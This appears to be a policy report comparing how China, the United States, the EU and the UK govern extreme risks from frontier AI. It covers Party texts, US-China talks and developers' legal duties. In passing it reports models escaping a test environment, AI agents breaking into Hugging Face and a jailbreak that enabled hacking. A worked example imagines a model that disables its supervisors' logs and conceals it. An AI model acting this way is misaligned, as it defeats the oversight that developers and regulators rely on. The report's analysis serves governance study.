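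Zhong cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of complete loss of control, gave the sceptic Yann LeCun's reply that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines, and concluded that a growing number of experts see a real risk. Zhong then offered milder policy advice, saying that companies should develop AI prudently, fit guardrails, limit what agents may decide and keep records of what agents do. Zhong firmly rejected giving up on AI and blamed the accident on America's market-led approach. Zhong therefore took loss of control seriously but also used it to argue that China governs AI better.

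Other writers used the speech to make different points. In August, two researchers from Fujian wrote an essay in the *People's Daily* that listed loss of control alongside made-up answers, faulty data and harmful content. They worried at least as much about being slow, because AI markets tend towards "winner takes all". On November 19, two Zhejiang academics opened an article in the *Guangming Daily* with all four questions, but wrote mainly about the gap between rich and poor countries and mentioned preventing loss of control once.

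Tang Shiqi, dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, gave the boldest answer in the August issue of *Qunzhong*, a Party journal in Jiangsu province. Tang thinks AI already reasons better than people, and asked whether humanity can avoid handing over its rule of the world. In Tang's view, people still have an advantage in intuition, morality and feeling, but Tang left open whether it will last. Because AI learns from a human record full of deceit, plunder and war, Tang expects relations between people and AI to be "complex and dangerous" until people treat each other better.

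A paper that cites Xi's questions is therefore poor evidence of what the leadership fears. His wording has made it safe to write about machines that think, and writers have used it to discuss whatever they already cared about.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi also presented the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a milestone. China had proposed it at WAIC in July 2025. On July 16, 2026, the day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Graylin and colleagues name Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus, Laos, Cuba and Venezuela among the reported founders. No major Western democracy signed. In September The Straits Times reported that Singapore was considering an invitation to a "China-led AI bloc", presumably WAICO.

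WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai. Graylin, who attended the conference, describes WAICO as an initiative for infrastructure and skills in developing countries. He mentions no power to inspect laboratories, test models or bind members to safety rules, and in August he was still waiting for its first substantive work programme. WAICO doesn't yet look like China's main vehicle for AI safety governance, which Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 it would become.

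Its priorities do match what many governments want. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva ten days before the signing and received more than 1,500 submissions. Governments put building capacity first, while most non-governmental groups put safety first.

Critics see WAICO as a way for China to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Defenders point out that its programme closely resembles a fund Guterres has proposed for skills, data and affordable computing power. Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intent and the defenders are right about the substance, and recommends that outsiders take part in any technical work on evaluation standards. That work would be the most relevant to extreme risk. A body that lends computing power to 29 countries could make safety tests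 a condition of the loan, but nobody has announced such a plan.

### September: the spy chief and the *Global Times*

In early September researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, warned publicly that AI could escape control and destroy humanity. On September 10 the *Global Times*, a nationalist Chinese newspaper in the *People's Daily* group, reported the warning under a headline about "doomsday". The article, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, included the researchers' caveat that AI did not yet pose an imminent threat of that kind.

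The *Global Times* was much less polite about the proposed remedy, attacking the calls to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted developers to "pace the frontier", and won rare agreement from the heads of OpenAI and xAI, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

The suspicion had some basis. In May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Anthropic had published a paper on two scenarios for global AI leadership. The company argued that advanced chips remain essential for training frontier models, and warned that Chinese laboratories could use gaps in export controls to get within months of American ones. A Chinese editor could easily conclude that Anthropic wanted everyone to slow down, China most of all. But Anthropic's motives don't affect whether the danger is real, and the same newspaper had just reported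 the danger without ridicule.

On September 13 Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency as minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a government outlet. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that two American models with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger the computer systems China most depends on. He also wanted better AI *anquan* (here clearly meaning "security") in all areas.

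Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, a Bloomberg column, that the essay does not mention human extinction. Chen's first concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could undermine social stability. The second was cyberattacks that harvest personal and sensitive data. Thorbecke's example of how the two could combine is a simulated breach of WeChat, which the Californian security firm Calif demonstrated that month. Much of daily life in China depends on the app, and its owner, Tencent, has since reduced the risk.

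Foreign newspapers read the essay as a statement about the Party's survival. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026) reported that Chen saw an immediate risk to the Party's grip on power. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argued more broadly that China's race for AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

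That is a fair description of Chen's priorities, but it says less about the government as a whole, since his job is to catch spies and protect the Party and he naturally writes about both. The day after his essay appeared, TC260 released Framework 3.0, which includes human survival in its principles. The two texts are compatible, because a government can fear American hacking this year and runaway AI later. But they suggest that Chen's ministry, which is more powerful than TC260, is focused on the hacking.

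Chinese companies gave another reason for calm. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American developers were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". This is an odd reason not to worry, since the companies would discover the danger only when they reached it. It was also out of date, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had already got round the limits of a British test environment in August.

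### The *Qiushi* article of November 16

On November 16, *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the Central Committee's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This summary comes from *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post cites Sheehan, who calls the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

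Framework 3.0 had already mentioned threats to human survival. *Qiushi* described how such a threat could arise: machine intelligence rises suddenly, the AI forms aims that people did not intend, and the conflict between its aims and theirs endangers humanity. This scenario is close to the standard Western argument about misaligned superintelligence and, unlike the one in the first two frameworks, doesn't require a self-aware machine.

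Readers disagree about what *Qiushi*'s phrase 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*) means. *Zhineng* means "intelligence", and *baofa* can mean a volcanic eruption, the outbreak of an epidemic or war, or a sudden spurt of growth. One reading is "intelligence explosion", a technical term from a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, which could do the same again, and so leave human intelligence far behind. But Chinese authors usually translate Good's "explosion" as *baozha* (爆炸), the word for a bomb exploding, so some Chinese readers take *Qiushi*'s phrase as the looser "intelligence burst".

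On the strict reading, AI drives its own improvement and people may lose the ability to slow it. On the loose reading, AI improves greatly in a short time, perhaps because companies are spending heavily on it, and people could still slow it by cutting off the funding. The strict reading seems more plausible because Framework 3.0 had described recursive self-improvement two months earlier. The warning about goals and survival is equally grave on both readings.

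How much the article commits the leadership is less certain. Sheehan's judgement rests on *Qiushi*'s standing, but the journal also prints Xi's speeches, and a warning under his name would count for far more than an ordinary article. According to jacquesthibs, some readers may take the November piece as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

The Party press had not moved steadily in this direction either. In January the *People's Daily* published a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. But in June *Qiushi*'s sister journal *Hongqi Wengao* carried an essay in which Yang Jianlei called panic about machines replacing people a "fog" that could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang described AI as a tool with no consciousness or values of its own, much as Tan Tieniu had told the legislature in 2018.

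The article does not call for slowing AI down. That is a large omission if the danger is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, because safety researchers would have very little time once it began. Chinese companies are meanwhile working on the self-improvement that would drive one. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. This fits what Graylin heard in Shanghai, where laboratories defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work".

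### From Geneva to Lima, 2024

The American government first had to persuade China to discuss AI safety. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview from May 2026, Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, recalls a "cold shoulder" from Chinese officials, who resented export controls and the growing competition over AI. He thinks they agreed to talk when they saw that the world expected leadership from the two strongest countries and that they had little to lose by talking.

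At their 2023 summit in San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Officials from the two countries first met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and exchanged views on AI's risks and global governance. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Lima statement is narrow, but it concerns one of the few ways today's AI could contribute to a catastrophe within minutes. It was also easy to make, since neither leader wanted to let a computer start a nuclear war. It gave neither side a way to check what the other's command systems do. And a person who has only moments to approve a machine's recommendation may have only nominal control over the decision.

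The second round of the dialogue never took place under Trump. Senior officials in his new administration, including Vice President JD Vance, openly mocked AI safety. Gewirtz believes Mythos changed their minds in the spring of 2026 by showing that dangerous hacking abilities already existed.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) collects both sides' public statements about the talks. Trump said the two leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised a protocol on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". On May 19 China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two sides had held constructive exchanges and agreed to launch a dialogue between the governments.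 The ministry's statement, as Fudan quotes it, does not use the word "guardrails" or mention a protocol.

Bessent's focus on terrorists and criminals made agreement easier because it left out what the two governments do with AI. It also left out AI that escapes from its developers. He undercut the offer a little by saying that America was able to talk because "we are in the lead", and that it would put American values into its rules and "roll those out to the world". China wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance.

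In the same ChinaTalk interview, Sheehan doubted that Chinese officials share the American fear of foreign terrorists with biological weapons. He argued that when they worry about enemies abroad, they mostly mean the United States. Gewirtz called this a bad take. He thought the Party plans obsessively for the worst case and is relatively calm about biological weapons because of its assumptions about what AI can do, which may be changing. If Gewirtz is right, better evidence of what the models can do could bring China and the United States closer. After his conversations in Shanghai, Graylin also expected more from joint work against misuse than from proposals about loss of control.

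American restrictions on chip sales were in the background throughout. The United States had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to around ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 for each, but Nvidia had delivered none when Fudan published its analysis on May 25. Several people told Graylin that the restrictions make Chinese AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly. That is plausible, but a laboratory with more chips might use them to train a bigger model instead.

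### An incident channel

One modest idea is a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI accidents. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into an American hospital's computers, it would look from the outside like an attack by Chinese hackers. A prompt message from Beijing could prevent retaliation and help the hospital's engineers stop the agent, if American officials believed it.

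At WAIC, participants in a session on AGI compared this with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the American and Soviet navies followed common rules to avoid collisions while remaining adversaries. For AI, China and the United States would need a shared list of incident types, a standard report form and thresholds for when to report, but they wouldn't need the same laws. Graylin and colleagues found Chinese participants willing to cooperate but doubtful that Washington would keep its word.

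In May, Sheehan had "very low expectations" for a hotline that either side would use as soon as something went wrong. He preferred technical talks on how to test models, partly because Chinese laboratories do far less testing for frontier risks than American ones. Even these talks would be sensitive, because a method for detecting a dangerous ability can help someone build it.

Xi was due to pay a return visit in September, and the Asia Society expected the leaders to meet on the 24th. The following month, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, told 澎湃新闻 that China and the United States should agree on bottom lines for loss of control and malicious use, starting with monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The *China Youth Daily*'s website republished the interview, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("Miailhe: If AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, what should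 we do?", 2026).

### "Joint guardrails", November 2026

Xi and Trump met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs.

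Trump's wording was firmer than in May, when guardrails were only a possibility. But "guardrail" could mean a ban on selling certain models to criminals, a shared safety test or a promise to phone the other government. Bessent's point is broader than the Lima statement because it covers military decisions in general. It is also weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

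The two governments have good reasons to describe the meeting differently. Trump can present guardrails as a deal, while Beijing, by keeping its account short, stays free to decide later what it agreed to. Miailhe had named Shenzhen and a second summit, in Florida at the end of the year, as the leaders' next chances to turn their general agreement into something other countries could join.

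## Duties on frontier developers in China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union and California have binding rules on the extreme risks of frontier AI. China's binding rules mainly concern services offered to the public, and its documents on loss of control and catastrophic misuse are mostly guidance. The US federal government relies on a voluntary review with unpublished terms, although in June 2026 it also used export controls to make a company withdraw two models. The United Kingdom tests models by agreement with their developers and has no law on frontier AI.

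### The European Union's systemic-risk duties

The AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024, covers companies anywhere in the world that put a general-purpose model on the European market. Its strictest duties for such models apply only to those that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the risk that a highly capable model does widespread harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Under Article 51, any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations (basic arithmetic steps) is presumed to pose this risk. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, and a company can argue that its model shouldn't be classified this way.

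A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 then gives it four continuing duties:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents and possible remedies
- protect the model and its hardware against attackers

Unlike these articles, the Act's preamble mentions biological weapons and loss of control. It also mentions models that copy themselves, but a preamble only guides interpretation. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to send a report on each model's risks to the AI Office, the part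 of the Commission that supervises these companies, and usually to bring in independent evaluators.

The code spells out duties that already exist in law, and a company that refuses to sign must show the Commission that it fulfils them in some other way. The code therefore has more force than TC260's voluntary frameworks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

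The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. For the first year, the European Commission could receive information and discuss it with companies but not punish them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under Article 93, the Commission can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

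The European Commission seems in no hurry to use its new powers to enforce the AI Act. A Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission's power to impose fines took effect only days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an association of small European technology firms complained that Europe had stayed silent about the intrusion.

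The Act also has a gap in incident reporting. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that it defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems (finished products), not for the models inside them. The definition also requires actual harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a model that tricked its supervisors in the laboratory but hurt nobody would probably not count. The code partly fills the gap, since its signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies its own weights (trained parameters) to an outside computer.

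### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, state laws impose the most detailed duties on frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws will take effect on January 1, 2027.

All three laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The legislators also used the same definition of catastrophic risk, which in the text of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

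- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This is far more precise than anything in Chinese law. A developer can check whether its model might help someone make a nerve agent, but a requirement to keep AI "controllable" leaves the developer to decide how to test for it.

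In California, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer sets danger thresholds, when it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it deals with models that evade oversight inside the company. The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

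The law lets the company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, but makes it illegal to break the promises in its framework. A company that pledged never to release a model able to attack power grids could legally release one only after weakening the pledge, and it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the cost of training such a model.

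Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. This exception means companies don't have to report every test that succeeds in provoking deception, but the state could miss an early warning if a model first shows the behaviour in such a test.

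New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model they had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such ban. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, so it serves as a company register rather than a safety permit. On November 17, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*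 (2026).

Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version that predates the governor's signature, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and the developer from tying payment to the result. It gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires a report on whether the company has met its obligations. An audit would expose a company that ignores its own framework, but not necessarily a weak framework, because the auditor judges compliance and not whether the model is safe. The signed law's penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level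 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

None of the three laws gives the state power to stop a release because a model is dangerous.

### Washington's voluntary review

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to create a classified benchmark of AI's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, none of this authorizes mandatory licensing.

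The benchmark covers only cyberattacks. A model that could help make a pathogen, or that repeatedly escaped human supervision, would not be a covered model unless it was also good at hacking. The order is therefore narrower than TC260's Framework 3.0 in the risks it covers, but it includes a test, the NSA's benchmark, which the framework does not.

Officials finalised the review's terms in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The terms were still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it.

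### Export controls on released models

The administration has also acted without a company's consent. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

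The dispute was over a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reportedly found one that made Fable 5 do hacking tasks it should have refused. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that it revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter.

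The legal basis was also doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military and intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export law covers the "release" of a technology, and a chatbot user never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department might answer that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on enough of its answers. But the department's own rules have not treated merely potential access to a technology as a release.

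Commerce lifted the controls after 19 days. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 became available again only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private.

In the same month OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to users vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) therefore calls the review voluntary "in name only". That seems right for the largest American companies, which now know what may happen if they refuse. But a normal licensing system has published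 criteria, a formal decision and an appeal. The Atlantic Council wanted Congress to require all three and to make emergency orders expire automatically after 30 days.

The Fable 5 case also shows the limits of early testing. The American and British governments had both reviewed the model before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers missed the jailbreak or knew of something similar and considered it tolerable.

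### Britain's testing institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the science and technology ministry and often tests frontier models before their release. Companies give it access by agreement, because no statute lets it demand a model, delay a release or impose a fine.

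The institute's strength is technical skill. In one of its tests, a model must complete a simulated cyberattack with many steps. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. That difference is too small to rank the two models, but both could sometimes carry out the whole attack. Developers in China don't have to run any similar test.

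The UK's Labour government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. Some general laws could still apply. The Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, makes it a crime to supply any article, including a program, believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company believed this, and could bring a case only after the company had supplied or offered the model.

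### Side by side

The table compares the four systems as of December 2026. China's column draws on the chatbot filing system, the ethics reviews and the October export controls described in earlier sections.

| | China | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Public services that can influence opinion, whatever the model's abilities | States: over 10²⁶ operations. Federal review: secret hacking benchmark | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others | No legal category |
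| Extreme risks in binding text | General human control in ethics reviews; no specific duty on weapons | State laws cover weapons, cyberattacks and evading control | "Systemic risk" in the articles; weapons and loss of control in the preamble | None specific to AI |
| Tests before release | Content tests by the company or its contractor; review by an ethics committee | The company follows its own published framework; federal access is voluntary | The company evaluates the model; code signatories usually add outsiders | Voluntary tests by the AI Security Institute |
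| Incident reports | Serious network incidents, within four hours for most operators | California: 15 days. New York and Illinois: 72 hours from 2027 | Without undue delay; deadlines of 2 to 15 days under the code | None specific to AI |
| Power to block | Refusal of a filing; export controls | Federal export controls; no state power to ban dangerous models | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None specific to AI |
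| Open-weight models | Publishing weights alone is largely outside the service rules | State laws apply; the federal review reportedly does not | Exempt from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk | No special rule |
| Maximum fine | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the gravest cybersecurity failures | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million elsewhere from 2027 | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | None specific to AI |

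China has the shortest deadline for reporting incidents. Under CAC measures on cybersecurity incidents that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report. But the measures cover harm to networks, data and services, so a laboratory that caught its model hiding its abilities would not have to report it under them. California's definition of an incident could cover the same event.

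Thresholds based on computing power are easy to check but can miss efficient models. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024. By that estimate, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

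Newer Chinese models are larger, and some probably exceed the European threshold. But chips are scarce in China, which gives developers there strong reasons to get more capability from less computation. The Commission can still designate a model that falls below its threshold. California cannot do this, but from 2027 its technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

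### Open-weight models

Anthropic withdrew its closed models in one evening, but nobody can withdraw weights that are already public. For open models, checks before release therefore matter more than powers to act afterwards, yet most governments impose lighter requirements on these models than on closed ones.

The US review reportedly exempts open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it focuses on the top closed products of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. One reason to accept the exemption is that open models lag behind those products, and another is that reviewing only American open models might send users to Chinese ones. But the lag won't justify exempting an open model that reaches the level at which officials shut down Fable 5.

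China's service rules also do not cover a company that only publishes model weights, though the October export controls may narrow this exemption, depending on how officials apply them.

California's law treats open and closed models alike, because "deploying" a model includes letting others copy or modify it. Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some technical documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

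Governments also have to deal with foreign models, and neither the United States nor China can block a release in the other country. The day after the Commerce Department's letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it, and advertised access without borders, according to a Lawfare article on the shutdown. Transformer concluded that export controls on one company can delay but not contain an ability that is spreading to others. GLM-5.2 was not necessarily as dangerous as Mythos 5.

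### A worked example: publishing a dangerous model

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It plans to publish the weights online next week, and will not run a chatbot itself. Its staff have found that the model can break into well-defended corporate networks. During ordinary laboratory work, outside any test, the model also switched off the logs its supervisors used to check on it, then hid what it had done.

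#### In China

If the company is in Hangzhou, its ethics committee should already have reviewed the project. The committee must consider whether people can control the model, and it can suspend the work if the risks change. A second review by outside experts is mandatory only if the project is on the high-risk list, for example because the company intends the model for automated decisions in dangerous settings. The company may plausibly deny this intention. It also does not have to file the model with the CAC, because it offers no service to the public.

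China's Cybersecurity Law bans supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks. The ban probably does not cover a general-purpose model that can break into networks, because the model also has other uses. A developer does not have to report disabled logs to anyone unless they led to a serious network incident.

Officials encourage the company to take further precautions. Framework 3.0 warns of models that deceive their evaluators and recommends safeguards that match the risk. The May guidelines on agents call for ways to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour. A careful company that read both documents would postpone the release.

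The state could use export controls to keep the weights from going abroad, since posting them online gives foreigners access. It could also stop any Chinese company from turning the model into a public chatbot. In practice, a call from the CAC might be enough to delay publication, but officials would first have to know about the model's behaviour, and no rule clearly obliges the company to report it.

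#### In the United States

A company in San Francisco must publish a framework and follow it. It may legally release such a model only if the framework allows the release and the company publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases the weights. It also can't mislead the public about the danger, so a report that called the model easy to supervise would be a violation.

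The company must report the disabled logs to California within 15 days if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The model's hacking ability makes that hard to deny, though a lawyer might argue that switching off a log does not make a disaster materially more likely. The company could also publish the weights next week, file its report the week after, and still meet the deadline.

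The company can ask the NSA whether its model meets the federal definition, but the review won't apply if the reported exemption for open models is accurate. The US government could still send an export-control letter. Its legal case would be stronger than it was with Fable 5, because the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export-control powers.

The letter would have to arrive before the upload, because export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and the copies could not be recalled anyway. California officials might know about the danger but cannot block the release. They are allowed to pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law does not require them to.

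#### In the European Union

The European Union imposes the strictest duties, and they apply to any company that makes its model available there, whether the company is in Paris, San Francisco or Hangzhou. The model is twenty times over the threshold, so the company should have notified the European Commission long before the planned release, and the open-source exemption does not apply.

The company must test the model and reduce the systemic risks. This may be hard to do if it publishes the weights. A closed service can refuse requests for attack code and ban customers who keep asking, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's trained refusals. The company might have to take the hacking ability out of the model, or offer it only through a service that the company controls.

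The disabled logs probably don't count as a serious incident under the Act, since nobody suffered harm, but the company must still weigh them as evidence in its risk assessment. Signing the code is voluntary, but if the company signs, it must assess loss of control separately and tell the AI Office how it justified the release.

The Commission could ask for documents, examine the model and demand that the company restrict or withdraw it. But developers don't need its approval before release. A company willing to risk a fine could publish a model, and a recall even a few days later would remove only the official copy, not any that others had already downloaded.

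#### In the United Kingdom

A company in London has no duty specific to frontier AI. It doesn't have to test the model for hacking, publish the results or report the disabled logs. The AI Security Institute would want early access, and most large developers would probably agree because the institute's testers may find faults their own staff missed. If the company refused, ministers could ask it to wait, but no frontier AI law would require it to.

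The Computer Misuse Act could make the directors hesitate, because they know the model can break into companies, and an internal email predicting that criminals would use it could become evidence at a trial. But any prosecution would come after the release.

### Does China regulate AI more heavily?

American opponents of AI regulation often present China as the heavy regulator. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that U.S. government vetting of models could come to resemble China's system, in which the state can veto which AI products people use and what those products say.

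That description is accurate for public services and their content. A small Chinese company with a mediocre chatbot may need to go through the CAC's content tests and filing process before launch. An American or European company of the same size would have none of the frontier duties described above, though ordinary privacy and consumer protection laws would apply. China's system also covers many more companies because it has no minimum for computing power or revenue.

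No binding Chinese text requires a developer to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, attack critical infrastructure or deceive its operators. The European Union requires developers to test for systemic risks, and California requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks and to follow that approach. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the largest possible European fine is about 40 times the Chinese maximum, and for one with $10 billion it is about 200 times. A Chinese laboratory that releases a frontier model worldwide may therefore have stricter legal duties on extreme risks in the European Union than in China.

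There are two good objections to that conclusion. First, Chinese ethics reviews start before a project does and cover models that are never released, whereas the AI Act mainly covers models on the market. Second, if review committees began to demand evidence about deception and self-copying, China would have an earlier check than Europe has. The current rules allow committees to ask for this evidence but do not require them to.

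Chinese officials can probably stop a company without a specific legal power, so a comparison of legal texts understates their control. The pressure on OpenAI in June suggests that American officials can do something similar. But informal power helps only when officials learn of a danger in time. The EU requires companies to give notice of their largest models, and California requires reports on deception and internal risks. China has a register of chatbots, but it does not have a comparable rule requiring companies to tell the state when a model in the laboratory has become dangerous.

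## How much the documents mean: rival readings and the evidence

Specialists interpret China's texts on extreme AI risk in at least four ways. Some see real and growing concern, while others see language that binds nobody. Some think "control" mainly means control by the Party, and some think Beijing regards AI as a powerful technology that it can manage. The conduct of companies and testers is evidence for judging between these views. Chinese developers did not fulfill their first international safety pledges, but in autumn 2026 several of them took safety measures that no Chinese rule required. Regulators have mostly made rules about harms that were already visible.

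### Real and growing concern

Matt Sheehan, Scott Singer and the analysts at Concordia AI base their argument on the trend from one document to the next. In 2024 TC260 wrote one sentence about a future loss of control, and two years later it described models that already deceive their testers.

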